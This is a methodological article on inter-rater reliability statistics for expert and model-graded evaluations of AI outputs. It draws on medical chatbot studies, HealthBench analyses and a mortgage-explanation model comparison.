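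The most useful figure here is the number of rejections. The two raters rejected ten explanations between them, but they never rejected the same one. If "inappropriate" meant that the explanation cited an illegal ground, a lender should be much more worried by those rejections than reassured by the 90% agreement.

Percent agreement and kappa can both be high when both answers are common. Sterna and colleagues had two coders check whether a chatbot had told the user to limit or stop talking to chatbots. The coders agreed on 41 of 43 replies (95%). Each answered yes for about 40% of the replies, so kappa was also high, at 0.90.

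### The forms of the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into parts. Let Vₓ be the variance due to real differences between explanations, Vᵣ the variance due to differences in severity between raters, and Vₑ everything else, such as lapses of attention or one rater's dislike of a particular phrase. For a single rater,

agreement ICC = Vₓ / (Vₓ + Vᵣ + Vₑ)

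consistency ICC = Vₓ / (Vₓ + Vₑ)

If Dana always scored half a point above Luis, consistency would be perfect but agreement would not. Averaging the scores of k raters divides both Vᵣ and Vₑ by k, because errors partly cancel out.

These choices matter a lot. With Vₓ = 0.5, Vᵣ = 0.25 and Vₑ = 0.5, the same data give four results:

| | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.40 | 0.67 |
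| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Papers usually label the agreement forms ICC(2,1) for one rater and ICC(2,k) for the average of k raters, and the corresponding consistency forms ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k). Some write A for agreement and C for consistency, as in ICC(A,1). ICC(1,1) is for studies in which different people score each explanation, which makes it impossible to separate raters' severity from other errors. Readers need to know which form a paper used to interpret a result such as "ICC = 0.75".

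Consistency is a reasonable choice when every rater scores both models, because differences in rater severity then cancel out. Agreement is the right choice when the score itself matters, as in a claim that the tuned model averages 4.4, or when different people score different explanations. The average form measures the reliability of the panel's mean score. The single-rater form measures the reliability of one loan officer's score and can be compared between studies with different numbers of raters.

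The ICC treats the step from 1 to 2 on a rubric as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Medical studies commonly use the ICC anyway, and this assumption probably does little harm when the anchors are well spaced.

| Study design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters score everything, categories without an order | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters score everything, ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, the same number per explanation, categories without an order | Fleiss' kappa |
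| Any number of raters, any scale, with or without gaps | Krippendorff's alpha |
| As for alpha, but nearly all scores are alike | Gwet's AC2, next to alpha |
| Every rater scores everything, scores treated as numbers | ICC |

### What averaging does to reliability

The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of one rater, r, into the reliability of an average of k raters:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

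It is the same formula as the one for Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of items. One study in the next section found a single-rater ICC of 0.269. Three such raters would average to

R = 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525

and it would take eleven of them to reach 0.80. The gain comes from cancelling errors that differ between raters. If all eleven overlook the same kind of mistake, their average overlooks it too.

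The formula also works backwards:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)·R)

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports rater agreement for PDSQI-9, the instrument for AI-written summaries of medical notes. It gives an ICC of 0.867, which it calls strong, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, which it calls moderate. The ICC is a consistency coefficient for averaged raters, so its meaning depends on how many raters were averaged. Seven physicians took part, but two scored only a subset, and the results table refers to five evaluators. The single-rater ICC would be about 0.57 if five raters were averaged and about 0.48 if seven were.

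The separate results for each attribute also point to five:

| Attribute | Reported ICC (averaged raters) | Single-rater ICC if k = 5 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.43 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.24 | 0.308 |
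| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

Alpha describes the scores of individual raters, not their average. Unlike a consistency ICC, it also counts differences in severity as disagreement, so it should normally be a little lower than the single-rater ICC. This holds for seven of the eight attributes with k = 5, and would hold for none with k = 7.

The "strong" 0.867 and the "moderate" 0.575 are therefore almost the same finding. An average over five physicians is quite reliable, but a hospital that had one physician score each summary should expect a reliability of about 0.57 overall and about 0.43 for accuracy. One physician's scores would thus be much less reliable for catching invented facts.

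The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy ICC, 0.790 to 0.793, is far too narrow for a little over a hundred summaries. The interval for the matching Cronbach's alpha, 0.724 to 0.845, is more believable.

### The effect of spread

Dana and Luis had an alpha of 0.91 on four explanations of mixed quality. Now suppose they score four good ones. Dana gives 5, 4, 5 and 4, and Luis gives 4 to all of them. They again match on two and differ by one point on the other two, so Dₒ is still 0.5. But the scores now vary so little that Dₑ is only 0.43, and alpha falls to 1 − 0.5/0.43 = −0.17, even though the two loan officers are no worse at rating than before.

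The ICC behaves the same way because Vₓ is in its numerator. If Vₑ stays at 0.5, single-rater consistency is 0.80 when Vₓ is 2, 0.50 when Vₓ is 0.5, and 0.17 when Vₓ is 0.1. A researcher can therefore raise a coefficient by adding bad examples, such as the deliberately faulty summaries in the PDSQI-9 test. The PDSQI-9 coefficients fairly describe agreement on that mixture, but a hospital choosing between two good models should expect lower coefficients.

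Zhao and colleagues show how large the effect can be with real experts. The same three clinicians rated ChatGPT and DeepSeek on the new mothers' questions and on two other tasks. These are the lowest and highest ICCs among the dimensions of each task:

| Task | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions based on guidelines | 0.186 to 0.470 | 0.406 to 0.726 |
| Real questions from the women | 0.339 to 0.826 | 0.606 to 0.934 |
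| Nursing care plans | 0.446 to 0.749 | 0.708 to 0.899 |

Both models did well on the standard questions. The panel's final correctness score was 4 for all 90 of ChatGPT's answers and averaged 3.88 for DeepSeek's, which left little variation for measuring agreement between the clinicians. The models differed much more on the women's own questions, where the single-rater ICC for correctness was 0.741.

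However, Zhao and colleagues pooled the two models' answers when they calculated the ICCs. For the completeness of answers to the women's questions, ChatGPT averaged 4.68, and every set of answers from DeepSeek had a final score of 3. The gap between the models accounts for about 86% of the variance in the final scores, by a rough calculation from these figures. The excellent ICC for completeness (0.826 for one rater) therefore mostly reflects agreement that ChatGPT's answers were more complete, and is little evidence that the clinicians could pick out DeepSeek's worst answers. The pooled ICC suits researchers who only want to know which model is better, but a lender that wants raters to find bad explanations from a model it already uses needs the ICC for that model alone.

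A coefficient for a single model can instead understate agreement if the model's scores barely vary. In the study by Sterna and colleagues, alpha for separate models ranged from 0.84 to below zero. It was below zero for four models that took the user's delusions at face value for all 30 days. The students agreed about these models more than any others, giving them a 1 almost every time, but the coefficients alone would suggest that they agreed least.

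### Thresholds and where they come from

Many papers use a word to describe the level of agreement a coefficient shows. Zhang and colleagues called their oncologists' agreement "substantial", one of the labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. Landis and Koch illustrated their methods with two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and described the divisions between their labels as arbitrary. The psychologist Cicchetti published another set in 1994 for tests used in clinical assessment. Zhao and colleagues used the bands that Koo and Li proposed for the ICC. Krippendorff's limits come from content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories and draw conclusions from the counts.

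| Guideline | Bands | A coefficient of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Slight to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80, then almost perfect | Substantial |
| Cicchetti | Poor below 0.40, fair to 0.59, good to 0.74, then excellent | Good |
| Koo and Li | Poor below 0.50, moderate to 0.75, good to 0.90, then excellent | Moderate |
| Krippendorff | At least 0.80 for firm conclusions, at least 0.667 for tentative ones | Tentative conclusions only |

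Caban calls it a "category error" to use the Landis and Koch labels as a standard of acceptability for AI graders. Caban instead proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for ratings of safety or bias, and 0.80 when scores decide whether to deploy a system. Linking the threshold to the consequences is sensible. But the new numbers are also conventions and have the same weakness as the old ones, since a developer whose alpha is 0.60 can raise it above the threshold by adding some terrible explanations to the sample.

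The labels are also easy to apply to the wrong form of a coefficient. Sterna and colleagues judged their ratings of emotional support too unreliable to use, with an alpha of 0.350 and a single-rater ICC of 0.365. The ICC for the average of the four students' ratings was 0.697, which is "good" on Cicchetti's scale. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only "good" would not expect such low agreement between individual raters.

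It is better to base the threshold on how the scores will be used. If one underwriter's score decides whether an applicant receives an explanation, the single-rater value has to be high, because nothing corrects that underwriter's mistakes. If a developer compares two averages over 100 files, random errors mostly cancel out, and a single-rater value of 0.40 may be good enough. A low value is still a reason to re-examine the rubric. Sterna and colleagues first asked their students to flag any reply that told the user to leave the conversation and see a professional. Alpha was only 0.171, and the share of replies flagged ranged from 6% to 38% across students, who had understood the flag differently. After the researchers split the flag into two clearly defined levels, two coders checked a sample and reached kappas of 0.68 and 0.90.

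### How often papers report agreement

Caban's August 2026 survey covers 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, mostly about evaluating AI agents and language models. It found that 26 of them (47%) gave no chance-corrected agreement statistic. This is a slight undercount, because another five reported only percent agreement, which is not corrected for chance, bringing the total to 31. On the other hand, five of the 55 were guides, surveys or theoretical papers with no ratings of their own, and several others scored answers with a fixed program, such as a software test, so they had no raters to compare.

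Caban used a purposive sample, picking papers to cover different kinds of practice. One category was benchmarks with automatic scoring, which would not be expected to report an agreement statistic. The 47% is therefore not an estimate for the whole field, and it does not specifically concern expert ratings of explanations. It does show that well-known papers often omit agreement statistics.

Caban also concluded that 44 of the papers (80%) had used no agreement statistic, used an unsuitable one or reported it incompletely. This figure is less reliable. Caban reports that three language models coded the same papers independently, and that the four raters agreed well on which coefficient a paper reported (alpha 0.834) but much less on whether it suited the study (alpha 0.536, below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work). The four raters' estimates of misuse ranged from 61% to 84%.

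### What to report for each dimension

One coefficient for the whole rubric can hide a dimension on which raters barely agree, as the PDSQI-9 results for comprehensibility show. A study like the mortgage one should therefore give these figures separately for risk relevance, decision appropriateness and explainability:

- how many raters scored each explanation, and how many explanations they had in common
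- how often raters gave each score from 1 to 5, for each model
- how often two raters gave the same score, and how often they were within one point
- Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales, or an ICC with its exact form, for one rater and for the average
- the same coefficient for each model separately
- each rater's mean score, and the agreement between each pair of raters

For a yes/no flag, it is more useful to report how many explanations at least one rater flagged and how many every rater flagged than to report a coefficient. If most scores are 4s and 5s, AC2 is worth adding, but it should not replace alpha.

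Each coefficient also needs a confidence interval, which will be wide in a small study. Suppose the three loan professionals read the same ten files, which gives 20 explanations, and their single-rater consistency was 0.50. The 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The study would need more shared files to narrow the interval much, because calculating another coefficient adds no data.

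## Why experts disagree, and what a study can do about it

A low agreement coefficient shows that raters differ, but not why. Three loan officers might give the same explanation a 2, a 3 and a 5 because they disagree about what a lender owes an applicant, because they interpret an anchor differently, because they guessed differently about a fact missing from the file, or because one was tired. A clearer anchor helps when raters interpret it differently, but does little about the other causes.

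Two medical studies from 2026 looked for the causes. One interviewed the raters, and the other analysed tens of thousands of judgements.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The replies gave advice rather than explaining a decision, but the method was the usual one for expert ratings. The psychiatrists had 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience. In a 90-minute calibration session, they went through the scales, discussed the anchors and practised on other replies. Each then rated every reply alone on eight factors from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it.

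| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
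| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every factor. The pooled ICC is 0.269, but the ICCs for the eight factors average only 0.21. Pooling probably raises the figure because the raters agreed that some factors deserved higher scores than others, which doesn't show that they agreed on which replies were better.

The paper's abstract states that suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category, but in the detailed results, disagreement was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Disagreement was measured as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 3, 3 and 4 would give 0.44, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 would give 0.67. The average was 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest of the ten categories. The gap between suicidal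 thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but a gap between categories near opposite ends of a list of ten is more likely to look significant by chance. Disagreement was high on the most dangerous topics, but not dramatically higher than elsewhere.

Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the AI's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as systematic disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative simply because one rater is consistently harsher than another. If Dana gave ten explanations a 4 and Luis gave all ten a 2, alpha would be −0.9, even though they never ranked any two in opposite orders. Rater C's boundary scores barely vary, so they show very little about which replies C thought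 were better.

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed replies that could not. Rater B cared about whether the person would seek help, and worried about safe replies so cold that the user would close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context, and gave high boundary scores only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks, and that better calibration would not remove the disagreement.

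Part of the paper's argument depends on the direction of the two harm scales, which it describes inconsistently. In the printed rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, but in the results, the researchers treat higher scores as more harm. They therefore interpret Rater C's 4.73 and 4.78 as the most worried scores of the three, and as a sign that C was consistently strict. But the raters saw the rubric's descriptions next to every reply, and if higher scores meant more harm, all three psychiatrists would have thought the average reply from a mainstream chatbot was close to deadly. Rater C much more likely saw the least harm in the replies. C's scores can still reflect a real outlook, but it would be that the replies were safe but cold and short on disclaimers, rather than the strict outlook the paper describes.

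The interviews are also too weak to support the conclusion. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of the outlook from that person's habits. The researchers analysed the interviews to explain patterns they had already found in the scores, and a person's explanation of a past judgement, like a model's, can be plausible without being faithful. No one rated the same reply twice, so it is unclear how consistent each psychiatrist was. The study does show that three qualified people can apply very different standards after a reasonable calibration session. Jafari and colleagues make the same point when they call the results an existence proof.

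### What 60,896 judgements show

For HealthBench, physicians also checked a large set of AI answers against the test's shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each being one criterion applied to one answer, and exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases.

Their statistical model splits the variation in the judgements into three parts. Differences in how strict the physicians were account for 2.4%. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, since answers meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% is a residual, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as noise, meaning the way individual physicians react to particular cases and each physician's own inconsistency.

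That reading is wrong for part of the residual. Some answers meet a criterion and others don't, and because the model has no term for the case, this variation is counted in the residual. The residual would have been over 80% even if every pair of physicians had agreed about every answer.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians who did so at random would disagree in

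2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 35%

of cases, but the real figure was 22.5%. The share of variation that physicians judging the same case have in common is therefore about

1 − 0.225 / 0.354 ≈ 0.36

Differences between criteria account for 16 of these 36 points. The other 20 must come from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

| Source of variation in the judgements | Share |
|---|---|
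| Physicians' strictness | 2% |
| Criteria | 16% |
| Differences between answers that physicians agreed about | about 20% |
| Disagreement about particular cases, and inconsistency | about 62% |

About a quarter of the supposed noise is therefore agreement. The rest is still by far the largest part, so the general conclusion that disagreement depends mostly on the case still holds. The correction also gives a figure, 0.36, that can be compared with the ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another study. Borgohain and Mariathas compare that ICC with their 2.4%, which measures differences in strictness, not agreement.

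No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the 62% comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. The share could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Choosing different physicians would not have helped much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual graders, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, though they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded.

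Missing information made a much bigger difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (reference) |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

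An odds ratio of 2.55 means that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high. Real medical ambiguity made no difference, which is plausible because the physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two doctors who both know that a question is unsettled can easily agree on whether an answer presents it as unsettled.

The rise in disagreement from 13% to 28% when context is missing matters in practice. Borgohain and Mariathas play it down because missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but that measure is too pessimistic here. With two physicians per case, disagreement either happens or doesn't, and even someone who knew the exact risk for every case could not predict most of the outcomes. A better reason for caution is that the comparison does not adjust for the criteria, so physicians may have applied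 more contentious criteria to the underspecified conversations.

### Clearer rubrics and fuller files

A better rubric could reduce disagreement among the psychiatrists, as the boundaries scale shows. The scale's anchor for 2, "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", combines two faults. The anchor for 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, gives no diagnosis and never mentions that it comes from an AI only partly fits each anchor, so Rater C could fairly give it a 2 and Rater A a 4. Some of the disagreement that Jafari and colleagues attribute to conflicting values therefore comes from a fault in the scale.

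Three yes/no questions would work better: whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether it gives a diagnosis or treatment plan. The psychiatrists would probably agree on most of the answers. They would still disagree about how much a missing AI disclaimer matters, but the researchers could report how often each model includes one and let whoever decides whether to use the model judge its importance. Similarly, loan officers might agree completely on whether a denial mentions the applicant's strengths, even if they disagree about whether it should.

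One objection to rewriting criteria is that they explained less than 7% of the variation in disagreement in HealthBench. But physicians had already agreed on those criteria, so the result shows only that carefully written criteria are about equally contentious. Rewriting a bad one could still help. A stronger objection is that a rubric made entirely of factual questions no longer uses the experts' judgement, which is the reason for hiring them. Some dimensions, such as risk relevance, require that judgement.

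When experts disagree because they are guessing at missing context, a study can help by supplying it. One of the psychiatrists described having to imagine who would receive a reply, and said "I might imagine a different person than you do". Loan professionals have the same problem with the Ohio refinance. One might assume that the lender had the debt-to-income ratio and the public register left it out, while another might assume that nobody had it. These assumptions lead to different views on whether denial was right. The study could settle the matter by adding a sentence about what the lender knew and another on its policy for missing ratios.

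The added context should normally be information that the models also had. If raters see a credit report that neither model saw, they will mark explanations down for omissions the models could not have avoided. Real files also have gaps, and a study that fills all of them will find more agreement than the lender should expect in daily use. It may help to keep some incomplete files and report their results separately.

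### Adjudicating, averaging or keeping the views apart

When experts still disagree, researchers often have someone settle it. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians per case judged whether answers met the criteria. On the 911 criteria worded identically for both, they agreed 75.6% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.512). Reviewers then settled the disagreements to produce a single set of labels.

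Adjudication works well for mistakes. If one loan officer reads the income in a file as $42,000 and another reads it as $24,000, a third person can check the file. Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists. Where experts hold different but defensible standards, one of them has to give way, and the final label suggests a consensus that never existed. The more senior or confident person may also win regardless of the merits. A sensible rule is to adjudicate only questions that someone can answer from the file or a regulation, to hide from the adjudicator which model wrote the explanation, and to publish the original scores as well.

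Averaging is easier and cancels random errors, but Jafari and colleagues object that it also combines the raters' different standards into a score that reflects no one's judgment. When Rater A gives a reply a 4 on boundaries and Rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which means a partial disclaimer on their scale. Yet the reply may contain no disclaimer, and both psychiatrists may know that. The average also depends on who is on the panel. With two raters like C and one like A, most boundary scores would have been lower.

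The objection is weaker when every rater scores both models, because differences in severity then cancel out. But researchers still need to check whether the raters prefer the same model. Suppose three professionals each score the tuned model 1.0 point higher than the untuned one, while another three report gains of 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5. Both panels average a one-point gain, but one person in the second panel thought the tuned model was worse. The averages in the mortgage study could come from either pattern.

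The alternative is to report each view separately. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as something to study rather than remove from the data. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their outlook before they start, so that the results show how a model performs by the standards of each outlook. They also propose that when experts are split on a type of case, a system should act more cautiously on it or pass it to a person.

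A panel of three has at most one or two people per view. A lender would need several raters for each, and should check that raters who state the same view score alike. If two underwriters who both say that risk comes first agree no more with each other than with everyone else, their stated view does not explain their scores. The lender should also ask raters specific questions. Answers to "Should an explanation for a denial mention the applicant's savings?" will probably predict scores better than a statement of general philosophy. Reporting results separately for each view shows whose standard decided the choice of model, but the lender still has to make that choice.

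### Can a model grader replace the experts?

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had language models apply PDSQI-9 to summaries of medical notes. The best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost five cents per summary and took 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. On 40 test summaries, its median score over seven runs had an ICC of 0.818 with the median score of seven physicians. Replacing one physician with the grader did not significantly change the panel's reliability. But with only 40 summaries, the test could have missed a moderate change. Many of the summaries also contained deliberate faults, which makes agreement easier.

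Since experts don't agree perfectly, nobody can expect a grader to agree perfectly with them. The usual test is whether it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another. For yes/no criteria, the usual measure is macro-F1. The researcher first calculates

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

for the criteria that were met. TP is the number that both the grader and the expert marked as met, FP the number that only the grader marked, and FN the number that only the expert marked. The researcher then does the same for the criteria that were not met, and averages the two. A score of 1 is perfect.

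Outside medicine, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) applied the same test to a grader that compared AI-written research reports. Five people judged each of ten pairs, and the researchers counted matching choices. The results from this and the medical studies are close to the human level:

| Study | Measure | Experts with one another | Grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas, on HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader | Macro-F1 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on theme | 0.709 |
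| *JHealthBench-L*, on cases shared with HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.728 | 0.667 to 0.674 |
| *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.772 | 0.759 |
| *ClinConsensus*, small model trained on physicians' labels | Macro-F1 | 0.772 | 0.826 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Matching choices | 58% | 68% |

Two of the graders agree more with experts than the experts agree with each other. This doesn't show whether the graders recognise quality or follow a cue that experts happen to like, such as length. Suppose each expert independently picks the better of two reports 70% of the time. Two experts then agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a grader that always picks the better report agrees with each expert on 70%. The numbers would be the same if each expert picked the longer report 70% of the time and the grader always picked the longer one.

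The trained grader in *ClinConsensus* had another advantage, because it was apparently trained and tested on the same 250 cases with the same criteria. The test answers came from different models than the training answers, so its 0.826 shows how well it grades answers from new models, but not how well it grades answers to new cases. GPT-5.1 was also stricter than the physicians. It marked 37% of criteria as met, whereas the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%.

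*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model graders. Among the 13 whose agreement rates it compared, the median agreement with experts was 83%. Such rates depend heavily on how a study defines agreement. One grader matched at least one of several experts 83% of the time but matched the majority only 51%, because almost any answer matches somebody when experts are divided. In another study, a grader that checked medical concepts had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators, which fell to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. This kind of failure would matter to a lender, because catching altered facts is one of the main things it would want from a grader.

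Results also vary by dimension. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four graders with three clinical experts on replies from nine models. The graders ranked the models much as the experts did for guidance and informativeness, with consistency ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95, but the values for safety and relevance were only 0.26 to 0.73. The safety values may make the graders look worse than they are, because the experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference to rank. The graders were clearly too generous about empathy, by up to 0.82 points.

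Newer models still do not reliably rank tools as experts do. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model graders mostly picked the same best tool as clinical specialists but ranked the others differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Combining the graders gave −0.067. Agreement between graders does not guarantee sound ratings either. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that three graders ranked 32 models almost identically (correlation 0.99) but agreed much less about individual outputs (0.72). It also found that sharing the structure of a rubric was enough to produce 62% of their total agreement.

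### The same side in 59 of 60 pairs

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how a model grader can pass validation and then fail on a close comparison. The researchers paired short stories by "reasoning" models, which are further trained to work through problems before answering, with stories by similar models without that training. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs. They gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models and agreed hardly more than by chance (alpha 0.070). The model grader chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%).

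Comparing the readers' 55.2% with the grader's 98.3% exaggerates the contrast, because the first is a share of votes and the second is a share of pairs. If seven readers each had a 55.2% chance of preferring the reasoning model's story, independently of one another, their majority would choose it in about 61% of pairs, which is still far below 98.3%. In the 20 pairs that compared DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, the readers slightly preferred V3, giving R1, the reasoning model, 42.9% of their votes. The grader chose R1's story in 19 of those pairs.

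The researchers had built this grader from the settings that best matched human ratings of 97 older stories, where it reached a correlation of 0.644. Those stories ranged from human writing to the output of weak early models, so they varied widely in quality. The new pairs were much closer in quality, and the grader's verdicts on them were almost uniform even though human readers were divided. The grader tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may explain some of its choices between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but R1 and V3 hardly differed in sentence length.

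A tuned model and its baseline can easily be this close, so a developer who wants to use a grader should test it on explanations from those two models, one dimension at a time. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a good design for this test. Three senior physicians who had not written the criteria judged the same answers as the grader, without seeing its verdicts. To see how well a qualified human does at the same task, the researchers then assessed each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. The pass mark is less well designed, because a grader could pass if the confidence interval around its score included the physicians' average. A smaller test gives a wider interval, which makes it easier to pass with less evidence.

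Graders also hide the kind of disagreement that Jafari and colleagues found. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a grader must settle on one interpretation of a contested criterion. A developer can partly avoid this by writing out the competing interpretations and running the grader once with each. For risk relevance, one run would ignore omissions, as Dana does, and the other would take off points for them, as Luis does. If the tuned model wins both times, the developer does not have to choose between the two loan officers' readings. If it wins only under Dana's reading, the tuned model may be naming relevant facts while leaving out the ones that decided the case, and a professional should read those files.

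## What differs between a tuned model and its baseline besides the explanation

When a loan officer prefers the tuned model's output, the cause can be anything that differs between it and the baseline's output. Each output contains a decision as well as an explanation, and tuning usually changes both. Researchers may also have run the two models with different settings, or spent months working on one and a few minutes on the other.

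### How often the two models decide differently

In the mortgage study, the tuned model matched the lender on 84.5% of test files and the baseline matched on 62.7%. The two models therefore made opposite decisions on between 22% and 53% of the files. The share is lowest if the tuned model matched the lender on every file where the baseline did. It is highest if the baseline matched the lender on all 15.5% of files where the tuned model did not, because the tuned model alone then matched on another 37.3%.

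Better decisions alone would have won the tuned model some comparisons. Suppose the experts always chose the output with the right decision, and tossed a coin when both decisions were right or both were wrong. They would then choose the tuned model in

½ + (0.845 − 0.627) / 2 ≈ 61%

of comparisons, whatever c is. That is about 18 out of 30, and the real number was 24. The ratings give a similar answer. If every right decision scored 5 for decision appropriateness and every wrong one scored 1, the tuned model's better accuracy would raise the average by 4 × 0.218 = 0.87. The actual gain was 1.7. So if the rated files were like the test files, better decisions explain at most about half of the largest gain.

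But the rated files may have been different, because Cheng and colleagues do not say how they chose them. Suppose the experts thought the baseline's decision was right in 12 of the 30 comparisons and the tuned model's in 29, and gave every right decision a 4 and every wrong one a 1. The averages would be 2.2 and 3.9, as published, and the tuned model would get 78% of the choices under the coin-toss rule, even if the explanations did not differ in quality. A random draw from the test files would rarely produce such a set, but a researcher looking for instructive examples could easily choose one.

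The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. Cheng and colleagues report precision (the share of a model's approvals that the lender also approved) and recall (the share of the lender's approvals that the model also approved). With about 75% of applications approved by lenders, these figures imply the following:

| Share of test files | Baseline, officer prompt | Tuned, officer prompt | Baseline, applicant prompt | Tuned, applicant prompt |
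|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 58% | 74% | 58% | 87% |
| Model denies, lender approved | 27% | 8% | 27% | 2% |
| Model approves, lender denied | 10% | 7% | 10% | 15% |

With the officer prompt, the tuned model improved mostly by approving loans that the baseline had wrongly denied. The baseline less often made the opposite mistake, as with the Ohio refinance, which it wrongly approved. When the decisions differ, the expert is also comparing an approval, which mostly lists strengths, with a denial, which mostly lists risks.

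The difference matters even more for the consumer ratings. Participants chose the message they would prefer to receive as the applicant, and on at least 29% of test files the tuned model's message was an approval and the baseline's was a denial. If people always chose the approval on those files and chose at random on the rest, they would choose the tuned model 65% of the time. They actually chose it 78% of the time, so approvals could account for about half of the tuned model's lead over an even split. Satisfaction, which had the largest gain, is also the score that an approval would most obviously raise.

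By the same calculation, approvals rose from 74% to 87% of files after the third training stage, on tone. The model then approved about 60% of the applications that lenders had denied, up from about 30%. Cheng and colleagues write that this stage did not materially alter the decisions, because accuracy with the applicant prompt fell only from 84.0% to 82.5%. Accuracy barely changed because wrong denials fell as wrong approvals rose.

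### Whether a wrong decision lowers the explanation's score

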